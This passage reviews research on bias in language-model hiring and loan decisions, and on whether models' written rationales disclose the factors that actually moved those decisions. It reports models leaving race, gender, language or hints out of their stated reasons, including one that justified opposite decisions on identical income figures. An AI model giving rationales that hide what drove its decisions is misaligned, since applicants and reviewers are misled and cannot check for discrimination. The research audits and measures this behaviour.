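Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether models make fairer hiring decisions when they have to justify them. They used 18 models and 4,100 artificial résumés for jobs in Singapore. They started with 100 résumés, one for each of 100 real job descriptions, and made 40 versions of each. Each version suggested that the applicant was a man or a woman from one of four ethnic groups, labelled Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian.

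None of the résumés included a name. They differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, which often remain after an employer anonymises applications. The models still identified the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. They inferred gender from activities and hobbies.

Tan and colleagues tested the models in two ways. In one, a model compared each version with the original résumé, which had no such details, and could declare a tie. In the other, it scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group included a top-scoring résumé for a job. They ran both tests with and without asking the model for two or three sentences of reasons before its answer.

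Résumés with Chinese and Caucasian markers generally did best, and those with Malay and Indian markers did worst. Some activities could suggest useful skills, so the researchers also tested four models on résumés that differed only in the languages listed. All four models preferred the Chinese version most often, even though the job descriptions had no explicit language requirement. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups ranged from less than 1 percentage point for Mistral Small to 13 points for GPT-5 mini.

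Asking for reasons slightly increased the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 points in the scoring test. But the effect varied by model. The gap widened for nine models and narrowed for nine in the comparisons, and it widened for ten and narrowed for eight in the scoring test.

These results do not establish that asking for reasons amplifies bias in general, although Tan and colleagues warn in their abstract that it "may amplify bias". They used a sign test, which counts how many models got better or worse and ignores the size of the change. At least 14 of the 18 models would have to change in the same direction for the result to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could miss a modest effect.

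The average gap could also rise without any increase in bias. The difference between the best and worst of eight groups cannot be negative, so random variation tends to make it larger. The order of the groups also varied slightly more between models when they gave reasons, as one would expect if asking for reasons made the results noisier. However, the overall ranking is not just noise, because it was fairly consistent across the 18 models.

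Together with Karvonen and Marks's results, this is good evidence against relying on written reasons to remedy bias. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for reasons removed its race gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the job became more selective. Effects on other models varied. An employer using this approach would have to test its own model with and without reasons, under realistic hiring instructions.

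In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash scored invented freelancers for software projects and briefly explained each score. Gender and ethnicity had little effect on the average score, but signals such as experience carried different weight for different groups. If a model writes that an applicant has too little experience, the statement may be true and still leave out that the same lack of experience would have lowered the score of an applicant from another group by less.

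### A name that changes the salary but not the tone

Keita and colleagues, who found that models estimated higher salaries for male versions of the same résumés, also asked the models to recommend each candidate in up to three sentences. This request was separate and did not include the models' salary estimates, so the recommendations do not explain those estimates. They do show whether a recruiter reading them would notice any sign of the difference.

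The researchers counted adjectives that suggested warmth and those that suggested agency, or assertiveness. Every model used a larger share of warm adjectives in recommendations for women, by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, and a larger share of agentic ones in recommendations for men, by 0.3 to 2.1 points.

Much of this difference in warmth came from the résumés themselves. The female versions contained words such as "empathetic", which the models often repeated. When the researchers removed words from both recommendations that differed between the two résumés, the difference largely disappeared for some models. But DeepSeek kept 70% of its difference when instructed to act as an ordinary recruiter.

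A smaller experiment with 300 résumés separated the effect of the name, title and pronouns from that of the descriptive words. When the descriptive words stayed the same, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's salary estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of four models. They had little detectable effect on the adjectives. Across four models and two recruiter roles, only one of the 16 differences in warmth and agency was statistically significant. In that case, men received fewer agentic adjectives, the opposite of the usual pattern.

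DeepSeek, for example, gave the man a pay estimate $1,208 higher. The share of warm adjectives differed by 0.04 points and the share of agentic ones by 0.4 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. An auditor who checked only for gendered language would probably have missed the pay gap. But counting adjectives is a narrow test, and the recommendations could still have emphasised different qualifications.

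Explanations can also help some applicants more than others. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a system that rejects two equally qualified people. It tells one that the application lacked evidence of leadership experience and that the employer might reconsider later, but tells the other only that they do not meet the current requirements. Neither explanation mentions a protected attribute, and only someone who can compare the two can see the difference.

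### Why the studies disagree about who benefits

The studies disagree on which applicants language models favour. Karvonen and Marks found gaps in favour of Black and female applicants. Using the same résumés, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found several shifts in the same direction that the models did not mention. Keita and colleagues found higher salaries for men. In Singapore, Tan and colleagues found that models favoured Chinese and Caucasian markers, and that men did better than women in the scoring test. Vohra and Ravikiran, in their September 2026 audit, found only a small advantage for minority applicants when models rated applications one at a time.

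The age of the models explains part of the disagreement. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gave the same test to 14 models. The only one from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, advanced applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names, and men 1.9 points more often than women. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four had no clear race gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, had no clear gap by race or gender.

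The direction of bias can also vary with the kind of decision. In that study, a DeepSeek model advanced women 2.1 points more often than men, but in Keita and colleagues' study, a DeepSeek model estimated salaries about 2% higher for men. The two studies used different résumés and may have used different versions of DeepSeek. Even so, an audit of interview decisions cannot show whether salary recommendations are fair.

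Realistic details, such as the company descriptions that Karvonen and Marks added, may explain some of the remaining differences. A simple test that finds no bias therefore does not rule out bias in an employer's actual setup. Much newer models have replaced Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so the models employers use today may not have the same gap.

This disagreement limits what anyone can claim about the direction and size of bias in language models generally, but it does not undermine the finding that a model's reasons can leave out a factor that influenced its decisions. If race influenced a decision and the reasons mention only experience, they are equally incomplete whether race helped or hurt the applicant.

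When a model shows no bias, an explanation that omits race may be accurate. The null results are therefore not examples of rationalisation, but they also do not show that the model's explanations are generally faithful. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* provides no evidence about faithfulness because it allowed the models to answer only "yes" or "no".

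## Testing whether a language model's stated reasons leave out what moved the decision

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test only race and gender, so they could not have discovered other factors that influenced their models' decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues have automated the search for such factors. One language model proposes details that might sway a decision, another rewrites applications to test each detail, and a third reads the rationales.

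The procedure looks for unverbalised bias, meaning a factor that consistently shifts a language model's decisions but that the model does not cite in its written rationale. "Bias" here means only a consistent shift, so the factor could be an applicant's race or a sound reason that the model did not write down. An outside auditor can run the test without seeing inside the model, as long as they can run thousands of test applications through it.

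### The procedure step by step

1. Propose candidate factors. Sort the applications into groups of similar ones, take a few from each group, and ask a language model which details might influence a biased reader. Arcuschin and colleagues used 30 applications for each kind of decision. The proposing model sees only the applications, so it cannot pick factors that happen to match the decisions.
2. Write two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. Have another model rate a sample of the pairs from 1 to 5 for how cleanly they isolate the factor. Drop the factor unless at least 75% of the pairs score 4 or 5.
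3. Run the original applications. If more than 30% of the rationales already cite a factor, drop it to save money, because the model is not hiding it.
4. Submit both versions of each application and record the decisions and rationales.
5. Use McNemar's test to check whether the flips favour one direction.
6. Read the rationales of the flipped pairs. Count a pair as citing the factor if either of its two rationales does.
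7. Report an unverbalised bias if the shift is statistically significant and at most 30% of the flipped pairs cite the factor.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor tests whether mentioning a women's sports club affects the software that rejected Ruth. Of 1,000 matched pairs, 910 get the same decision with and without the club, and 90 get different decisions. The software accepts only the version without the club in 65 of those 90 pairs, and only the version with it in the other 25. Mentioning the club therefore lowers the acceptance rate by 4 percentage points. McNemar's test gives a statistic of (65 − 25)²/90 = 17.8 and a p-value of about 0.000025.

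The auditor then reads the rationales for the 90 flipped pairs. If 9 of them (10%) cite the club, it counts as an unverbalised bias. If 45 (50%) cite it, the procedure treats the club as openly stated and drops it. Stating a factor does not make it lawful to use, and a model that openly marks women down for a women's club is still discriminating. The auditor should therefore keep a separate list of the factors dropped this way.

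The rate covers only flipped pairs because the other 910 contain no evidence that the club mattered, so there is no reason to expect their rationales to mention it. Including them would understate how often the rationales cite the club when it affected the decision. If rationales cited the club in 45 of the 90 flipped pairs and in no others, the rate would be 50% over flipped pairs but 4.5% over all pairs.

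A rationale cites a factor if it uses the factor to justify the decision, whether by name or in other words. Merely repeating a line from a résumé does not count. Arcuschin and colleagues' definition also counts rationales that raise a factor only to dismiss it, but they later describe some such cases as errors. It would be better to count dismissals separately, because if a model writes that religion is irrelevant to a loan while religion still affects its decisions, the rationale is false as well as incomplete.

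Because the procedure tests many factors, it uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors. For 80 factors, the threshold is 0.05/80, or about 0.0006. The p-value for the sports club is well below that. The earlier example of 90 flips split 60–30 has a p-value of about 0.002, so it would not pass. With 90 flips, the split has to be at least 62–28.

To save money, Arcuschin and colleagues start with about 200 applications and double the number at each stage. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one would cause extra false alarms, so they require much stronger evidence early on. With 80 factors, stopping halfway requires a p-value of roughly 0.000001. They also stop testing a factor if it has at least 25 flipped pairs but a simulation gives it less than a 1% chance of reaching significance.

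These stopping rules cut the cost by about a third. The whole study cost about $5,000 at January 2026 prices. For a new audit of 100 factors on 1,000 applications, the researchers estimate $80 to $200 for preparation and $10 to $350 for each model tested.

### Hidden factors in seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions. They found 52 unverbalised biases, with an average shift of 3.4 percentage points. Most of those in hiring were between 3 and 5 points. The 52 overlap because several factors were often different ways of testing the same thing, such as changing a first name or changing only the pronouns.

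| Factor that helped the applicant | Decision | Model | Shift (points) | Flipped pairs citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Minority religion | Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Being a woman | Admission | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Spanish ability | Interview | QwQ-32B | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Formal tone | Loan | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 | 2.4% |
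| Flawless English | Loan | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 | 1.0% |

In one pair of loan applications, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the version that listed him as Caucasian, writing that the income was implausible for a janitor and might indicate fraud. It approved the version that listed him as African American, describing the same figure as a strong income.

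Spanish ability and formal tone were new findings. The Spanish result came from an IT job that did not ask for the language. The researchers then tested Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models, with 200 pairs per language, to see whether language skills in general raised acceptance. Spanish raised it by 3.5 to 5 points, French and German had little effect, and Mandarin had a large effect on one model. This hints that the models were responding to ethnic background, but none of the results were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

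Of the 90 factors tested in hiring, the procedure dropped 59 because GPT-4.1's rationales openly cited them and 25 because they had no significant effect. The remaining six were unverbalised biases. Whether a model cites a factor can depend on the decision. Three models left English proficiency out of their reasons for loan decisions, but in a follow-up test on hiring, 79% of responses openly cited it, and it shifted decisions by 21.5 points.

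Every unverbalised gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic one favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid discrimination may have overcorrected, but they did not test this directly. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) supports part of the idea. It found small demographic effects in models trained only on ordinary text, and much larger ones in models trained further to follow human norms. The further-trained models favoured female and Black candidates, but they also penalised disabled candidates, which overcorrection does not explain.

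### One talkative model, and the effect of reasoning training

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics far more often than the other models. For one race factor in admissions, 67.5% of its ordinary rationales mentioned race, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1 and 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The procedure found no unverbalised biases for Grok in admissions, mainly because it had already dropped 87% of the factors as openly discussed. A low count of unverbalised biases can therefore mean either that a model is fair or that its rationales openly mention the factors that bias its decisions.

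An explanation may mention an influential detail only because the model mentions everything. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) accounts for this by testing whether explanations mention influential details more often than details that don't affect the decision. A model that comments on every applicant's ethnicity, whether or not it matters, would not score higher for doing so.

Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length before answering, did not clearly make models more open about their reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built on the same base. In loan decisions, each model had three biases that its stated reasons left out, and each cited about 97% of the factors that significantly shifted its decisions. But the biases differed, since only the reasoning model favoured women and only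 the ordinary one favoured formal writing.

In an earlier experiment by James Chua and Owain Evans, reasoning models acknowledged planted hints, such as a professor's suggested answer, 59% of the time, compared with 7% for ordinary models. A professor's advice may be easier for a model to recognise and report than its own response to a name. But the loan comparison covers only one pair of models, so it cannot settle the matter.

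### Checking that the procedure works

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether the procedure could detect hidden bias by giving a model known biases involving 20 factors, in both directions. The procedure found 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%) and got the direction of each one it found right. It also filtered out all 40 openly stated biases. It missed the other six hidden biases because the model reading the rationales mistook related terms in ordinary financial reasoning for citations of the factor.

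The planted biases were strong, so the 85% figure does not apply to shifts of 3 or 4 points. With the hiring study's 1,336 résumés and a corrected significance threshold of 0.001, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 5 points if the decision flips in 20% of pairs, or 3.4 points if it flips in 9%, and it will miss many smaller shifts. Five runs of the loan test on one model all found a gender bias, but only two found an ethnicity bias, so a single run that finds no bias is not enough to clear a model.

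Two of the researchers also labelled 100 rationales by hand. The model that read rationales in the main study agreed with their consensus 84% of the time, and the best alternatives reached 90%. When it was wrong, it tended to mark a citation where the humans had found none, so the procedure is more likely to miss a hidden bias than to report one that doesn't exist.

About a third of the 52 biases have published 95% confidence intervals that include zero, but these intervals are too wide because the researchers used a method for two unrelated groups, which ignores the pairing. For Spanish ability, the published interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7 points, but the p-value from the paired test implies an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.6.

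The 30% cutoff is arbitrary but seldom decides the result, since only 8% of the factors with flipped pairs had citation rates between 20% and 40%. A bigger problem is that a pass or fail result doesn't show how many people received incomplete reasons. With a shift of 21.5 points, English proficiency must flip at least 215 of every 1,000 pairs. If the rationales for 21% of those pairs don't cite it, about 45 pairs have rationales that omit a decisive factor, even though the procedure classes that factor as openly stated. Auditors should report the size of the shift and the citation rate for every factor, whether it passes or fails.

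### Flips that happen by chance

Arcuschin and colleagues collected one answer per version with random sampling turned on, so the decision flipped by chance in some pairs, and the rationales for those pairs correctly omitted the factor. Suppose a factor causes 40 flips and the model cites it in all 40, while another 100 pairs flip at random. The citation rate is then 40/140, or 29%, and the procedure wrongly reports a hidden bias.

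The sports club result is more convincing. Its 65–25 split implies that the club caused at least 40 flips. Even if all nine rationales that cited the club came from those 40, the other 31 omitted it.

Chance matters more when the effect is small. In the hiring tests from *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), changing demographic details altered GPT-6 Luna's shortlists about as much as rerunning the same request did, and altered GPT-6.1 Sol's even less. An auditor should submit some unchanged applications twice to measure how often decisions change by chance. When two versions of an application get different decisions, it also helps to resubmit both several times and read the rationales only if the difference persists.

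### Edits, missing candidates and proxies

Many details are hard to change without changing others. The quality check removed 167 of the 257 hiring factors, including age, because the edits that made applicants look older also gave them more experience. The hiring test therefore did not measure age discrimination. Some questionable edits passed the check. For example, in some versions where the applicant spoke Spanish, the applicant had also translated technical documents, which is extra work experience.

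*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that language models reversed a large share of their decisions when résumés presented the same qualifications differently. To account for this, an auditor can add a third version of each résumé that changes the wording but not the factor being tested.

Clean edits also have a drawback, because a pair that differs only in sex leaves out any effect of sex on education and careers. *LIBERTy* (2026) includes only these indirect effects in its CV benchmark, where gender influences the assigned quality label through factors such as education and work experience.

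The procedure can find a bias only if it is among the proposed candidates. Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring test used a single software job, so nothing in it prompted the model to propose factors that matter for nurses or drivers. Auditors can add their own candidates, and should include every protected attribute and known proxies such as career gaps.

Proxies are a more serious problem, because the procedure treats any factor cited in the explanations as harmless. With the career-gap screener, the explanations for every flipped pair would cite the gap. The procedure would then drop the gap from consideration because it was openly stated, even though the rule rejects far more women than men.

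The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the auditor signals race by adding membership in a historically Black fraternity, and the model's explanation praises the applicant's community ties. The procedure counts the explanation as not mentioning race, though an informed reader could connect those ties to race.

Finally, an omitted factor may be legitimate. In a side test on loans, the procedure flagged a model for favouring applicants who asked for less money relative to their income, without citing this as a reason. A lender can reasonably consider loan size relative to income, so the omission makes the rationale incomplete but is not evidence of discrimination.

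### Whether an omission makes a rationale unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omission as unfaithfulness. A short text has to leave out most of a model's computation, so it may be incomplete without misrepresenting the part it includes. They tested three small models on multiple-choice questions with hints added. When a hint changed the answer, the model's written reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time. But the same reasoning often passed other tests of faithfulness. One of these tests replaces the reasoning with three dots, and if the answer changes, the model was using what it wrote.

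They also generated 128 responses to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. For hints hidden in the question's formatting, extra attempts made little difference.

The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful rationales is sound, but Ruth gets only one rationale. A factor that appears in 10% of a model's rationales has an 81% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>), but it would still be missing from nine letters out of ten. Generating many rationales is more useful to an auditor, who can use them as an easy way to find factors to test.

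### Other tests of written rationales

A rationale can also cite something that made no difference. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test for both failures in *Walk the Talk?*. For each factor, they measure how much changing it affects the model's answers and how often the explanations cite it as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two.

In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, and the model has to say which is incompetent. The men's wealth had a large effect on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never gave wealth as a reason. Every explanation instead cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on the answers. The score for this question was −0.34. Arcuschin and colleagues' procedure could detect that the explanations left out wealth, but not that the reason they gave had almost no effect.

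The method can also be used to investigate a complaint about one decision. Repeating the question distinguishes a real preference from random variation in the model's answers. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 100 times to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. After they swapped the candidates' sexes, it still chose the woman 70% of the time, and none of its explanations mentioned gender.

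A single score can still mislead. On 30 questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, higher than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. But its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. In many of GPT-4o's failures, it said it declined to choose because the question was ambiguous, but left out that the mention of someone's identity had also prompted it to decline.

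Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other decisions. They show a second model one decision and ask it to predict the decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

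If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Scores ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The explanations therefore contain useful information, but 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

Mayne and colleagues also criticise tests that change one detail at a time, because these miss how details combine. They instead compare real records that differ in up to two details. When the task was to predict people's incomes, explanations were more likely to mislead when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. They conclude that the explanations failed mostly because complicated reasoning is hard to describe, rather than because the model was trying to hide social bias.

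This is encouraging about explanations in general, but it is weak evidence about discrimination in hiring. If an applicant's sex changes 3 decisions in 100, an explanation that never mentions sex can still predict the other 97, so the omission would barely lower an average score. A matched-pair test, which changes only the applicant's sex and compares the decisions, is designed to find those three.

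The tests can disagree about the same change to a model's instructions. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) told the small model Qwen3.5-9B to ignore users' opinions about the right answer. Its score on Matton and colleagues' measure rose from 0.27 to 0.48. But among the answers that an opinion still changed, the share whose explanations disclosed this influence fell from 23% to 2%. An auditor who reported only one of these results could make the instruction look like either a success or a failure.

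Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision to fit the explanation. They ask the model for a decision and its reasons, delete every detail the model did not cite as a reason, and ask again in a fresh session. If the first reasons do not mention the applicant's sex, the second decision cannot directly depend on it. With planted opinions, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's score to 0.87. On questions about social stereotypes, the gains were smaller and uncertain. The number of hidden factors fell from 12 to 6 for the larger Qwen3.5-27B, but did not fall for Qwen3.5-9B because that model cited different details each time.

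An employer that used this method on Ruth's application would remove her name and sex if the first rationale did not mention them. It would also remove any qualification missing from the rationale, and would keep the career gap if the rationale mentioned it.

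## Whether human reviewers notice a misleading explanation

Many employers have a person check the software's recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The hope is that a recruiter who reads the reasons for Ruth's rejection will notice if they hide something. But the recruiter has to recognize that a respectable-sounding reason is misleading, and people often can't do this even with their own reasons.

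### How people justify their own biased choices

In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to assess applicants for jobs usually associated with one sex, such as police chief. Each participant read about either a man or a woman, who was either streetwise or well educated. Participants credited men and women with the same strengths and weaknesses, but changed their view of what the job required. They rated education as more important for a police chief when a male applicant was well educated, but not when a female applicant was.

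*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions, some about gender and some about race. Participants inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had, which let them judge by race or gender while appearing unbiased to others and to themselves.

Suppose a recruiter prefers a man with long experience to a woman with a better degree, and writes that experience matters most. If the man had the better degree instead, the recruiter might write that education matters most. Each note is sensible on its own, so a compliance officer who read only one would have no reason to question it. Claude 4 Sonnet did something similar when it treated the same military background as a minor concern for one applicant and a serious weakness for another.

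In one experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen had participants commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex. The discrimination disappeared, which suggests that the shifting criteria helped cause it and were not just an excuse added afterwards. But this was a single experiment about gender, and it involved no software. More recent participants also do not always show the bias that such a commitment is meant to prevent. Wilson and colleagues found no significant racial preference when participants chose between equally qualified candidates without advice. That result doesn't test whether people still shift their criteria, but it means an employer can't assume that committing to criteria in advance will have as large an effect today.

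### Screening résumés with biased recommendations

Wilson and colleagues then gave the same participants advice from a simulated AI system. The 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, each completed up to four rounds. In each round they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, as signalled by their names and membership of student and cultural groups. The fifth candidate was unqualified. Usable answers left him out, so each had to favour one pair of qualified candidates over the other, two to one.

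The first round had no recommendations. In later rounds, the recommendations treated the groups equally, favoured one group moderately, or favoured it every time. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked résumés. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Participants' chance of favouring White candidates |
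|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always favour White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favour other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always favour other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the extreme bias only slightly. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference, although most participants had little.

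The experiment made the recommendations easy to follow. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so a participant who accepted a biased recommendation still got a good candidate. Each participant also saw at most two biased shortlists, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern. A recruiter who knows the job well might overrule a recommendation that was plainly wrong. But real recruiters also choose between similar candidates in a hurry, and then a small bias in the software can decide who gets an interview.

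People who thought poorly of the advice were still influenced by it. Participants who called the recommendations poor quality were still 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the system always recommended the other candidates. Among those who called the advice unimportant, extreme bias that matched common stereotypes moved choices by only 4 points on average, while extreme bias in the opposite direction moved them by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily when it is obvious. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so it needs a dedicated test.

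### How the highlighted words change a reviewer's judgement

None of those recommendations came with an explanation. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested what explanations add. They showed 600 people 14 short online biographies, along with an AI model's recommendations, and asked them to decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The model was wrong about six of them, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

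A third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third saw highlights produced with LIME from a model that relied on job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The rest saw highlights from a model that relied on words associated with gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also "dance" and "engineering". The two models gave identical recommendations for all 14 biographies, so they were equally skewed.

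Participants gave the model with job-related words an average fairness rating of 3.5 out of 5 and the model with gendered words 2.5, a large difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. This difference was reasonable, because the question asked about the AI's procedures and one procedure did use gendered words. But a high rating is not evidence that the recommendations were fair.

Participants who rated the AI least fair overruled 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who rated it fairest. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when it highlighted gendered words than when it highlighted job-related ones. The extra overrules were no more accurate. Overall accuracy was between 57% and 59% in all three groups, about what participants would have achieved by accepting every recommendation (8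 out of 14, or 57%).

The explanations did change who was affected by the errors. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 22% of the men professors. Gendered highlights cut this gap from 19 points to 10, while job-related highlights widened it. People who saw gendered highlights became more willing to call any woman a professor, whether or not she was one. This spread the errors more evenly, but people got no better at finding them.

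### When the explanation names a proxy

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) directly compared a protected attribute with a proxy, whereas the job-related words in the previous experiment were not chosen to be proxies. Its 350 American participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had trained to favour men. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, which the model used. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model marked down people who had attended women's colleges. About three-fifths of the participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction.

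Each participant judged ten applicants, five of each sex. The model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time, a selection-rate ratio of 0.67. The researchers then told participants these results and explained that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones were associated with women. The others got only a general warning about proxies, with the example of postcodes as a proxy for race. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

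The table shows how each change affected participants who had the bar charts. The first two rows compare these participants with those who had no charts, and the last two compare the chart group's answers before and after the disclosure.

| Change | Rating of the model's fairness (out of 5) | Women accepted (points) | Men accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation that shows gender | −0.89 | −13 | −4 |
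| Explanation that shows university | +0.11 | −7 | 0 |
| Group results disclosed (university) | −0.43 | +7 | 0 |
| Group results and link to women's colleges disclosed | −0.66 | +10 | −3 |

None of the changes for men were statistically significant, and neither was the +0.11. All the others were.

When the chart showed a university, participants did not rate the model as less fair, but they accepted fewer women. Their comments suggest that the charts changed how some of them judged the colleges. People without charts relied on their own impressions, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With charts, some followed the model and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". They had found a new standard of merit that fitted the prediction, much as participants in Norton and colleagues' study found one that fitted their favourite candidate.

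The charts also raised participants' measured accuracy by 2 to 4 points. However, the researchers had built the data so that women repaid on time less often, so agreeing with the model's bias was partly scored as accuracy. This makes the gain a weaker reason for an employer to use the charts.

### Whether seeing the bias is enough to correct it

The fairness ratings in both experiments are consistent with reviewers looking for a protected attribute in the explanation and becoming less wary if they don't find one, so that they miss a proxy. If so, reviewers would tend to accept the career-gap screener's explanations, because these never mention sex and a gap sounds like a fair thing to ask about.

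The account predicts decisions less well. Goyal and colleagues' participants recognised the unfairness when the chart showed gender, yet the chart lowered their acceptance of women by 13 points. In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, gendered highlights made people more willing to overrule the AI in women's favour. The tasks may explain the difference. Being someone's husband is plainly irrelevant to being a professor, but some of Goyal's loan participants seem to have read the chart as information about who repays. One accepted a man because "according to AI, male gender is more likely to complete loan". Another wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Neither study tested this explanation.

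There is also evidence that people can correct bias once they notice it. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Alexandra Sach, in which 260 people chose between German and Turkish job candidates. Participants relied less on the AI's recommendations when they noticed the bias. In every condition of the loan study, participants' decisions were fairer than the model's own, although the explanations reduced this improvement.

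Explanations have helped people with other kinds of decisions, including trivia questions. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews studies in which people decided better with explanations than with recommendations alone. It cautions that some people may have improved only because they followed an accurate system more often, and that many other studies found that explanations made people worse at judging when to rely on the AI. A trivia answer is also easier to check than a hiring decision. The recruiter can't tell from Ruth's file whether the software would have accepted a man with the same experience.

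Whether people notice bias also depends on the kind of explanation they see. In a 2019 experiment by Jonathan Dodge and colleagues, described by Goyal and colleagues, explanations that showed the outcomes of similar cases helped people notice unequal treatment. Descriptions of how the model weighed each input made people more confident and more inclined to think the model was fair. In Goyal and colleagues' own study, one participant overruled a prediction against a woman after remembering that the model had approved a man with the same occupation. In the study of toxic comments described earlier, the six annotators who detected some racial bias from word scores had been asked to look for it, whereas recruiters usually haven't been.

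An explanation may also keep affecting people's decisions after they stop seeing it. In a 2023 experiment by Xinru Wang, Chen Liang and Ming Yin on bidding for rental housing, explanations of a biased model led participants to make less fair decisions, and they continued to do so after the researchers took the model away.

### Giving reviewers more than the explanation

If an employer shows reviewers explanations, it should also show them group results. In the loan study, telling people about the model's record and the women's colleges raised the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates by 0.16 among those who had charts. Most of this gain only offset the harm the charts had done. People with both charts and disclosures were not significantly fairer than people with neither, and the disclosures did not significantly raise the ratio without charts. Every participant got the disclosures halfway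 through, so practice may account for some of the change.

Group results are probably most useful when they cover the specific reason the reviewer is reading. A recruiter who checks 500 rejections by the career-gap screener will read the same sensible reason 500 times. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, one extra line could show that the screener had rejected 400 women and 100 men for that reason. Showing a similar applicant whom the software accepted would also give the recruiter a comparison.

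Reviewers should write down their criteria before they see any candidates, as Uhlmann and Cohen's participants did. If they use screening software, they should also do this before they see its recommendation or explanation, because either could lead them to add a criterion. None of these experiments tested setting criteria before seeing the software's output. As with fixing the explanation procedure in advance, people can commit to a bad rule, such as "no career gaps", so somebody also has to check the criteria against group results.

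There is weaker evidence that other ways of preparing reviewers help. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task often used in bias training, before screening résumés. Their choices followed racial stereotypes less, by about 13 percentage points in some comparisons, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

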